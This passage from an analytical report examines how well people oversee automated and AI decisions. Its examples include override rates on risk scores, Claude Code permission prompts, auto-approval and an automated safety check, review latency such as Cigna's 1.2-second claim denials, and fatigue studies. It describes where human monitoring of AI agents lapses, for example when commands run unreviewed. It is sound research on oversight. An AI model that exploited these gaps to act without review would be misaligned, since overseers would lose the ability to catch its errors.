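Eticas also describes the figure as 95% of police officers choosing not to alter the score, which is different from the share of scores left unaltered. In Poland, counsellors left more than 99% of results unchanged, but about half of the counsellors had changed at least one. Eticas concludes from the 95% that officers are delegating their decisions to the system. That may be true, but careful officers could have produced the same figure. Eticas had no access to the system's data, so it couldn't compare the scores officers accepted with what happened to the women afterwards.

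The direction of an override also matters here, because a woman gets more protection when an officer raises her score. By November 2024, the system had more than 100,000 active cases and classed about 85% of the women as facing little risk. The most dangerous mistake would be scoring a woman in that group too low. To see whether officers catch such mistakes, an analyst would need the rate at which they raise low scores, separate from other changes.

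In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals' assessments seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. When they match, the professional may have deferred to the score or reached the same conclusion from the same file. Recording the professional's view before showing the score would distinguish these two explanations, as Schlicker and colleagues did with half the participants in their heart-sound experiment.

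In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score, and a technical fault caused the system to display some scores incorrectly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were more likely to override the incorrect scores than the correct ones. In the terms used here, their catch rate was higher than their false-override rate, so their decisions depended at least partly on whether the score was right. The researchers could establish this because they could work out what the scores should have been, information that the Polish and Spanish figures lack.

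### Coding agents and the people missing from the log

The records of AI agents raise the same questions about a product that changes every few months. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. This gap shows that they are willing to refuse the AI in at least some situations, but not that they should refuse more commands. A plan for a whole task contains many choices a user might want to change, and rejecting it can be a normal way of refining it, whereas most commands are routine. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives better evidence that people miss dangerous commands, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

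The 3% also covers only prompts that people saw. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users have either switched off prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. Like the 49.3% figure for Polish counsellors, this counts anyone who has done so even once, so it doesn't show how many commands go unreviewed.

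When people leave the data, the override rate can move in either direction. Suppose 100 developers each run 100 commands a day. Half of them are careful and override 5% of commands, while the other half are careless and override 1%. The table shows what happens when either group switches prompts off:

| | Commands reviewed | Overrides | Override rate | Overrides per 100 commands run or proposed |
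|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reviews | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 3 |
| Careless half switches prompts off | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Careful half switches prompts off | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |

If the careless developers stop reviewing commands, the override rate rises from 3% to 5%, even though half of all commands now run without review. A manager who watched only the override rate would think scrutiny had improved. Adjusting for case mix wouldn't help, because the log contains no decisions from the developers who stopped reviewing.

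The last row should also be interpreted carefully, because developers who switch prompts off may supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and may include many commands.

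Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. An interruption that corrects the agent is an override, since it changes what the AI was doing, but a log that counts only answers to prompts would miss it. In such a log, oversight would seem to decline as users gained experience, because an experienced user who approves everything automatically makes no overrides at the prompt.

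The interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of attention. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

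The rise in interruptions could also come entirely from the switch to automatic approval. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action by hand and 21% when approval is automatic, regardless of experience. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, raising the share of automatic sessions from 20% to 40% raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. The true rates may be quite different, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users are more alert. They may interrupt more because they no longer get a prompt where they can say no.

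The comparison also may not follow the same people over time. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to automate from the start. Tracking the same users from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the difference comes from learning and how much from who became a heavy user.

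An approval prompt lets the user stop a command before it runs, whereas an interruption may come after the damage. This difference probably matters little for most actions, since only 0.8% appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's public interface for developers. But the irreversible actions include those for which a chance to refuse beforehand is most valuable. The share of actions with any human involvement was also lower on harder tasks, at 67% on highly complex ones compared with 87% on the simplest.

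Fewer interventions can accompany better results. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it much more likely that interventions fell because the AI improved, but it doesn't show whether staff still caught the remaining failures.

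### When the product changes who reviews what

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. The check lets commands it classifies as safe run without a prompt and blocks risky ones. When a command is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

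This makes override rates from before and after August hard to compare. People who still review every command are now more likely to have chosen to do so, and may be more careful than the average user was before. Others will see prompts mainly in sessions where the agent has already run into trouble, so a larger share of the commands they see may deserve refusal. Both changes would tend to raise the override rate, even if no individual reviewed more carefully. A control chart that continued across the change could signal better oversight when people were reviewing far fewer commands.

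Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic re-graded, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of those using the automated check and 6.3% of those using manual approval. Because these are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, a mode will look safer if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in it than in the other. The people who chose each mode may also have given the agent different work. The comparison therefore supports Anthropic's claim that the automated check is safer, but less strongly than a comparison of randomly assigned users would.

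To keep the override rate interpretable, an organisation could count every action its agents take or propose, whether or not a person reviews it. It would then also track the share of actions that a person had a chance to refuse beforehand and the number of human interventions per 1,000 actions, counting refusals and interruptions separately. In the example of the 100 developers, when the careless half switched prompts off, the share of actions that a person could refuse beforehand would fall from 100% to 50% on the same day that the override rate rose to 5%.

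## What does the time taken to decide reveal?

Decision latency can show that a reviewer approved something without reading it. A developer who approves a 400-word plan two seconds after it appears, for example, has not read it. A long delay doesn't show that the developer read the plan, because someone who takes ten minutes to approve it may have spent most of that time on something else.

### The shortest time a review could take

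A minimum reading time puts a number on "too fast":

T_min = t₀ + w/s

Here w is the number of words the reviewer needs to read, s is the fastest plausible reading speed, and t₀ is the time it takes to notice the output and click, about half a second. Most adults read English prose at 200 to 300 words a minute. To identify decisions that can't have involved reading, an analyst should set s to a speed that almost nobody exceeds, such as 600 words a minute, or ten a second.

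| Output | Words | Reading time at 250 words a minute | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line command | 10 | 2.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Short warning | 36 | 8.6 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Plan for a coding task | 400 | 96 seconds | 40.5 seconds |
| Report | 3,000 | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |

The minimum covers only reading. Comparing a plan with the code it would change takes longer, so a decision that exceeds the minimum may still be careless. The measure is nearly useless for a one-line command, because a developer can read the command in a second or two without considering whether it deletes the right folder.

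The word count should include only text that is new to the reviewer. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-up warnings at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. One common 36-word warning told doctors that nobody had entered a patient's dosing weight. For hospital inpatients, doctors closed warnings of this general type in a median of 2.1 seconds, about half the minimum in the table. But a doctor who has seen the same warning 20 times can recognise it from the first few words. Elias and colleagues suspect that doctors dismissed many warnings unread, but can't rule out that the doctors understood them in that time.

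Measured decision times also depend on when the clock starts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word, and the researchers timed responses from the moment the text was complete. Someone who read along could therefore answer almost at once. If a log of AI approvals used the same rule, careful readers could appear to have read nothing, so the clock should start when the first words appear.

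### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the conditions for which Cigna covered the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for rejection and a company doctor signed off. According to internal documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 at a time took ten seconds.

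The conclusion that nobody read the patients' files doesn't depend on how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had an average of 9.5 seconds per claim, which is too short to open a medical file and assess it.

Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It described the software as simple code matching without AI, and said medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. In a follow-up article, ProPublica listed four objections Cigna had raised to the original story, and Cigna didn't dispute the 1.2 seconds in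 any of them.

The timing is strong evidence that the doctors added no medical judgement, but it doesn't show how many of the rejections were wrong. If the matching rules were good, a doctor who read every file might have changed few decisions. Appeals wouldn't show the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient appealed over a $350 vitamin D test and won when an outside doctor read his records.

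Cigna already had the data that could have served as a warning. It sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

The legal questions remain open. A federal judge let part of a lawsuit over the process continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). In August 2026, the two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027.

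### Idle screens and batch approvals

Most decisions are quick, but a few appear to take extremely long, which makes the average misleading. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) used three years of hospital logs to calculate how long prescribers kept 25,965 drug-interaction warnings open. The median was 8 seconds and the longest was 4,913 seconds (82 minutes), probably because the prescriber had walked away or turned to something else. In a month with 200 decisions, that one warning would add about 25 seconds to the average.

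Elias and colleagues excluded decision times over ten minutes to deal with idle screens. An organisation could also record whether the review window was active. Neither step removes shorter interruptions, so some decisions that appear thoughtful will still include time spent on something else, such as a phone call.

Batch approvals can make review times look longer than they were. If a reviewer selects 50 outputs and approves them all after ten seconds, a log that times each one separately may record 50 decisions of ten seconds each. Every decision would pass a minimum of four seconds per output, although reading all 50 would take at least 200 seconds. The analyst should compare the time for the whole batch with the sum of the minimum times. The same check works for a reviewer with several windows open. If the minimum times for the outputs approved in one hour add up to two hours, the reviewer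 can't have read them all.

Acceptance and rejection times need separate charts, since a rejection often involves extra steps. Doctors treating hospital inpatients at Duke spent a median of 7.1 seconds on warnings that made them type or select a response, and 2.2 seconds on those they could simply accept. If a log combined the two, fewer rejections would reduce the median time even if reviewers read as carefully as before. For AI approvals, acceptance times are more relevant, because errors get through when reviewers accept them.

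### Which measure shows a growing group of instant approvals?

Suppose reviewers normally take a median of 20 seconds per decision, with about two-thirds of decisions taking between 10 and 40. The minimum reading time is 4 seconds. Some reviewers then start approving a few outputs after one second while handling the rest as before:

| Share of instant approvals | Median | Average of log times, converted back to seconds | 10th percentile | Share under 4 seconds |
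|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 s | 20.0 s | 8.2 s | 1.1% |
| 5% | 19.1 s | 17.2 s | 6.4 s | 6.0% |
| 12% | 17.7 s | 14.0 s | 1.0 s | 12.9% |

The median barely changes because most decisions still take as long as before. Taking logarithms of the times first reduces the influence of idle screens and gives very short times more weight. The 10th percentile, the time below which the fastest tenth of decisions fall, changes more than the median. The clearest measure is the share of decisions that take less than the minimum time, which rises more than fivefold when 5% of approvals are instant.

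The difference matters on a monthly chart of 200 decisions. If the chart signals when eight or more decisions take less than the minimum time, it will give a false alarm about once in 600 months. If 5% of decisions are instant approvals, it will signal in about 90% of months, compared with about half for a three-sigma chart of the average log time and fewer than 2% for a similar chart of the median.

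The share below the minimum is a proportion, like the override rate, so an EWMA or a CUSUM can also track it. But it misses people who slow down to just above the minimum, or who take 15 seconds over a document that needs five minutes of thought. The log-time chart can detect a general speeding-up of this kind, so it is worth using both.

### Do people who take longer catch more errors?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent, time spent on a task was one of the better indicators of whether they caught the hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer tasks had much higher odds of a successful fix (odds ratio 5.32, credible interval 2.50 to 11.35). When participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or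 thinking, compared with 43% when they didn't fix it. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the two outcomes.

However, the longer times don't necessarily mean that extra checking led people to the defect. Participants who found it also spent time correcting the code and testing it again. To isolate the effect of checking, a study would have to stop the clock when the participant first noticed the problem. An approval prompt comes closer to this, because the clock stops when the reviewer accepts or rejects.

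The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users and concluded that no single behaviour consistently marked good or poor oversight. A short prompt, for example, could mean that someone wasn't thinking or that they had specified the task efficiently. The experiment supports this conclusion. Participants went beyond the required automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, yet fixed only 28 defects. In 23 tasks, the additional checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again. Rerunning an example can take as long as writing a test that would expose the defect, so the time taken doesn't show which of the two someone did. Confidence ratings wouldn't have helped either, since participants gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect.

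People can also take longer to decide while becoming less discerning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, participants took longest to respond when the AI's explanation was extremely persuasive. Explanations led people to rely on the AI more, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. A manager who saw review times rise after adding such explanations might wrongly conclude that people were checking more carefully.

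Faster decisions can be as accurate as slower ones. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, asked 127 university students to enter 60 medication orders in a hospital prescribing system, with warnings on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. All the students then entered the same 20 orders and saw the same ten warnings. Those who had previously seen few warnings kept each one open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.2 seconds for those who had seen the most. The two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at 86.7% and 86.2%. Time spent on a warning did not predict whether a student handled it correctly.

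This is a clear counterexample to the idea that review gets worse when people decide faster, but it has limits. The students had little clinical knowledge, no patient could come to harm, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible. They were also much better at dismissing false alarms than at cancelling an order that contained an error. Overall accuracy could therefore hide a decline on the warnings that mattered most.

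### Less caution or easier evidence?

People usually make more mistakes when they have to decide faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. AI advice can complicate this trade-off. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure clearly reduced performance without AI, but the decline was less evident with AI. Time pressure did not make automation bias significantly more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse, which a count of how often people followed bad advice would not have shown.

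The drift-diffusion model describes how speed and accuracy are related. It treats a decision as a noisy running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries, here "accept" and "reject". The person decides when the total reaches one of them. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because a wider gap requires more evidence. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence moves the total towards the right answer, and is higher when the case is easier or the reviewer more skilled. If the total starts midway and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per square root of a second, then:

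share of decisions that are correct = 1/(1 + exp(−a·v))

mean decision time = (a/2v)·tanh(a·v/2)

The time needed to see the output and press a key comes on top. The starting point can also vary, since someone who expects the AI to be right may start closer to "accept". The table shows how these changes affect reviewers of an AI that is wrong 10% of the time:

| Reviewer | a | v | Starting point | Mean time | Catch rate | False-override rate | Override rate |
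|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.8 | 0.25 | midway | 14.1 s | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Less cautious | 5.8 | 0.25 | midway | 7.2 s | 81% | 19% | 25% |
| Has easier evidence | 8.8 | 0.60 | midway | 7.3 s | 99.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expects to accept | 8.8 | 0.25 | three-quarters of the way to "accept" | 8.6 s | 68% | 2.5% | 9% |

Less caution and easier evidence both cut the decision time by about half, but less caution lowers the catch rate while easier evidence raises it. The override rate distinguishes these two cases. It doesn't distinguish a reviewer with easier evidence from one who expects to accept, because both become faster and override about half as often as before. The reviewer who expects to accept misses about a third of errors, while the one with easier evidence catches nearly all of them.

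To separate these explanations, an analyst needs to know how long each decision took, what the reviewer chose, and the right answer for at least a sample of outputs. The sample must include enough caught and missed errors. In 200 decisions, the original reviewer would see about 20 wrong outputs and miss only two, far too few to fit the model for one person. Pooling data from several reviewers would help, as would having experts check more of the accepted outputs.

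Researchers developed the model mainly for single judgements that take a second or two. *A race to belief* (2025) applies the idea of accumulating evidence to trust in AI and human informants. The model may also suit a permission prompt, but a ten-minute code review involves many separate judgements, and a single drift rate fitted to all of them would mean little.

### Falling latency with a steady approval rate

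One of the warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues propose is falling review time with a steady approval rate. The steady rate does help to rule out some harmless explanations, but several others remain:

| Why decisions became faster | Expected change in override rate | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes fewer errors | Falls | Have experts examine a sample of outputs |
| The cases are simpler | Usually falls | Compare times within each type of case |
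| Reviewers have learned the task | Little change | See whether times level off while the catch rate holds |
| The AI's summaries are clearer | Could go either way | See whether times fell when the new summaries appeared |
| Reviewers have started to skim | Usually falls | Look for more decisions below the minimum and a lower catch rate |

Hospital records show that when Duke introduced a warning about uncontrolled blood pressure, doctors spent a median of 10 seconds on it in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. They may have learned where to click or stopped thinking about the answer. Elias and colleagues could not determine whether the time spent affected patients' care. Doctors at Duke also took a median of 5.2 seconds over patient-safety warnings and 2.6 seconds over the others, so they would appear faster in a month with fewer safety warnings. Clearer summaries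 might also speed up decisions, since Baysari and colleagues cite experiments in which better-designed warnings led to quicker responses.

If reviewers decide faster but the approval rate stays constant, a better AI or simpler cases become less likely explanations, because both would normally raise the approval rate. The pattern still fits two explanations equally well: experienced reviewers have become more efficient, or tired reviewers are working with an AI that has started making more errors.

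The combination also misses the simplest kind of failure. When the reviewers in the earlier example started to skim, their approval rate rose from 89.3% to 95.5%. A manager waiting for latency to fall while approvals stayed constant would never get a warning. A sudden rise in decisions made in less than the minimum reading time deserves investigation whether or not the approval rate changes.

An override rate can also seem constant because there is too little data to show a change. With 200 decisions a month, a 3% override rate could halve, from six overrides to three, without the manager noticing.

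A more revealing test is whether reviewers still take longer over longer outputs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar test based on complexity. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 seconds plus 0.24 seconds per word, so a 50-word output takes 17 seconds and a 400-word output takes 101. If practice cuts reading time by a sixth, these times fall to 15 and 85 seconds, and the long output still takes much longer. A reviewer who skims might spend 10 seconds on each. If most outputs in the queue are short, the median time would not show this difference, but a plot of time against length would. However, if the screen now shows a short summary of every output, even a conscientious reviewer's times may depend less on length.

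Logs can also show what reviewers did with the time. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 messages that primary care doctors opened in a hospital records system. Doctors viewed the relevant patient's record immediately after 34% of them. The share ranged from 28% for messages that only gave information to 55% for those recommending a medication. When doctors didn't go straight to the record, they kept the message on screen for a median of 15 seconds. An AI review log could similarly record whether someone opened the file that a command would delete. Opening the file wouldn't prove that the reviewer understood it, but it is better evidence of checking than another 15 seconds on the prompt.

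## Does reviewer fatigue appear as a measurable drift?

A reviewer's checking can get worse over an afternoon, over weeks of similar prompts, or over months of leaving the work to an AI. The vigilance decrement is a drop in detection as minutes or hours on a task add up. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt that keeps coming back. Skill loss is the fading of the ability to do the underlying job, which a reviewer needs in order to recognise a mistake. For someone who approves an AI's proposals, one would expect each to leave different traces:

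| | Vigilance decrement | Habituation | Skill loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds up over | Minutes to hours | Weeks | Months |
| Override rate | Falls | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| Decision latency | Rises | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| Catch rate | Falls | Falls, unless reviewers have learned which prompts are harmless | Falls |
| Likely remedy | A break | Fewer or different prompts | Practice without AI |

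For warnings, habituation would raise the override rate instead. Field studies match these expectations only in part.

### Over a single session

In the 1940s, N. H. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after about half an hour. Many laboratory experiments found similar declines, and rules now limit how long people screen airport baggage or examine cervical samples without a break. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies on the subject in a medical database but only four of people doing their real jobs.

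English breast screening allowed a much larger test. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned the second reader of each batch to work in the same order as the first or in reverse, across 1,194,147 women. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, reversing the order should improve cancer detection, because the last women on one reader's list come first on the other's. It made no difference, with cancer detected in 0.88% of women in the reversed-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group.

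An exploratory analysis of individual readers suggests why. Between the first and fortieth case in a batch, the share of women a reader recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, but the odds of detecting a cancer hardly changed (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). Recalling a woman resembles an override because the reader refuses to let a case pass as normal, so the equivalent of the override rate fell by more than a quarter without a detectable loss in cancer detection. Part of the fall came from differences among the women screened, as the modelled odds of recall dropped by 17% over 40 cases but by only 11% after adjustment for age and whether the women had attended before.

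The 2024 analysis used the same trial data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cancers detected, even after counting those that appeared as symptoms within three years. Nearly all the reduction in recalls came from fewer false alarms. A manager who saw only the recall rate and the time per case would reasonably suspect skimming. The increase in speed also differs from a classic vigilance decrement, in which people become slower and less accurate.

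The finding of no decline does not rule one out. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, the odds fall by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

A Norwegian study did find a small decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 200th case in a batch, the estimated catch rate fell from 88.6% to 84.8%, and the share of healthy women wrongly flagged fell from 5.2% to 3.8%. (Both catch rates are too high, because the study counted only cancers that at least one of the two readers had flagged.) By the formulas given earlier, the readers' ability to tell cancers from normal cases, d′, fell only from 2.83 to 2.80, but their threshold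 for objecting, c, rose from 0.21 to 0.37. They became more reluctant to object, much as searchers do when targets are rare.

The English and Norwegian results are more consistent than the headline findings suggest, since the English margin of error would include a decline as small as Norway's. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also interpret their data as a shift in threshold. They suggest that English readers recall women on such slight evidence that a stricter threshold mostly reduces recalls of healthy women.

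For override monitoring, this means that reviewers' behaviour can change a lot while the protection they provide changes little or not at all. It also means that session length affects the override rate. On the English figures, readers' average recall rate would fall from about 4.3% to 3.7% if they moved from sessions of 40 cases to sessions of 200. Adjusting a control chart for position in the session would also hide real fatigue, so it is safer to plot override rate against position separately.

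Such a plot can also help identify the cause of a decline. English readers began the working day with a recall rate of about 5%. After breaks of 20 minutes or more, the rate restarted at about 4.7% and then fell again. A partial recovery after each break points to time on task, because the effect of an improved AI wouldn't reverse whenever reviewers took a break.

The breast-screening results may not apply to every kind of oversight. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas a radar blip disappears. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, detection clearly declined with time only when bags arrived quickly. An approval prompt waits for an answer, as a mammogram does, but watching an agent that keeps working is like watching a radar screen. Mammogram readers are also trained specialists who audit their results, while a developer approving commands may never learn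 what they missed. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, detection did decline as the number of prompts grew.

Evidence from other jobs is also mixed. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) define decision fatigue in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* as a tendency towards less effortful decisions as the mental burden of deciding accumulates. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* reports a test on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical helpline, in which 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before seeing the data and found no evidence of decision fatigue.

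### When the order of cases imitates fatigue

The order in which judges heard cases may partly explain the best-known evidence of decision fatigue. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

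This explanation holds only if the cases late in a session deserved parole as often as the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order depended mostly on when lawyers arrived, judges didn't know the details of upcoming cases, and the pattern persisted after adjustment for criminal record and other features of the case. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disagreed after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last, and that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they adjusted for legal representation. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) says they didn't report whether it was as steep.

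Glöckner showed that a similar pattern can appear even if cases arrive in random order and the judge never tires. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who has a rough time limit for each session and postpones any case that would exceed it. With five minutes left, the judge could fit in 46% of the cases that would end in an unfavourable ruling but 12% of those that would end in a favourable one. If 36% of all cases merit a favourable ruling, about 13% of those that still fit would receive one. The postponed cases open the next session, which raises the favourable share just after the break.

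The simulated judge needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Without one, the pattern disappeared unless successive rulings were correlated and the analyst dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues did for their graph. The simulation therefore shows only that time management could have produced much of the decline.

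The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to 5% is an odds ratio of about 35, and Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large. One proposed mechanism is that mental effort depletes self-control, but when 23 laboratories tested this, they found an effect close to zero. Legal writers still often cite the hungry judges study when they discuss AI in the courts, which *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) warns against.

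An AI review queue could easily produce the same illusion. Since rejections often take longer than approvals, a reviewer with five minutes left before lunch may pick a few simple outputs and leave a suspicious one for later. Logged overrides would then fall before the break and recover after it, even if the reviewer was equally careful all day.

The Norwegian radiologists probably created a version of this problem. They correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases in a batch, compared with 3.8 beyond the 66th case. Backmann et al. think coworkers sometimes told the radiologists about suspicious cases, and the radiologists then read those first. The main estimates therefore exclude the first three cases, but any suspicious cases that the radiologists moved to a slightly later position would still exaggerate the decline.

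The usual remedy is to have software randomise the queue, at least within groups of similar urgency. Where that isn't possible, an analyst can compare the same type of case at different positions, for example routine commands among the first 20 decisions and among the 81st to 100th, but this accounts only for differences recorded in the log. The English study had a stronger check, because its two readers reviewed the same women's cases in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

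The simulated judge shows that random order alone isn't enough. The reviewer's choice of when to stop also has to be unrelated to the next case. An organisation could fix the number of cases per session or, like the English researchers, compare positions only within sessions that reached a given length. The researchers also dropped the first case of each session, which would help here because the reviewer may have postponed it.

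A fair comparison also needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 8% in the first half of sessions to 5% in the second, an analyst needs about 1,050 decisions from each half. One reviewer making 200 decisions a month would take more than ten months to reach the total of 2,100, while a team of ten would take about a month.

### Weeks of repeated prompts

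Habituation and overload can produce the same rise in dismissed warnings, but they need different remedies. A new design might regain the attention of clinicians who have grown used to a warning, but it won't help much if they receive too many warnings to sort through. In that case, the hospital needs to remove some.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings. Because acceptance of the drug warnings could hardly fall further, they were of little use for studying fatigue.

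Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, for example 14% instead of 20%. Reminders counted as repeats if the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% reduction in the acceptance rate. The number of patients and visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference. Ancker and colleagues conclude that complex work and uninformative reminders matter more than the amount of work.

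The study compared clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show that a given clinician would accept fewer reminders if the software issued more. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time to deal with them, which could explain the result. A yearly count of visits is also a crude measure of workload, because it doesn't show whether a clinician was rushed on a particular afternoon.

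Dismissing a repeated reminder may also be correct. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's later repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. A clinician who already knows that a patient doesn't want a vaccine has good reason to dismiss the next reminder about it. Likewise, if a coding agent keeps proposing a command that the developer has already judged safe, the override rate will fall even if the developer is as attentive as before.

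To test for habituation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders and looked for acceptance that started high and then declined. Only the prompt to offer flu vaccines to patients over 65 showed this pattern. They think the decline was probably due to a change in case mix, because as the season went on, more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. These clinicians were also receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial that points towards habituation, in which doctors' response to prompts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation could also explain the trends among Yu and colleagues' code reviewers and the doctors in Seoul.

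Some dismissals reflect bad timing rather than either explanation. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. The New York reminders usually appeared at that moment. If bad timing is the cause, the override rate should be high from the first day and stay high, so a control chart designed to detect change would never flag it.

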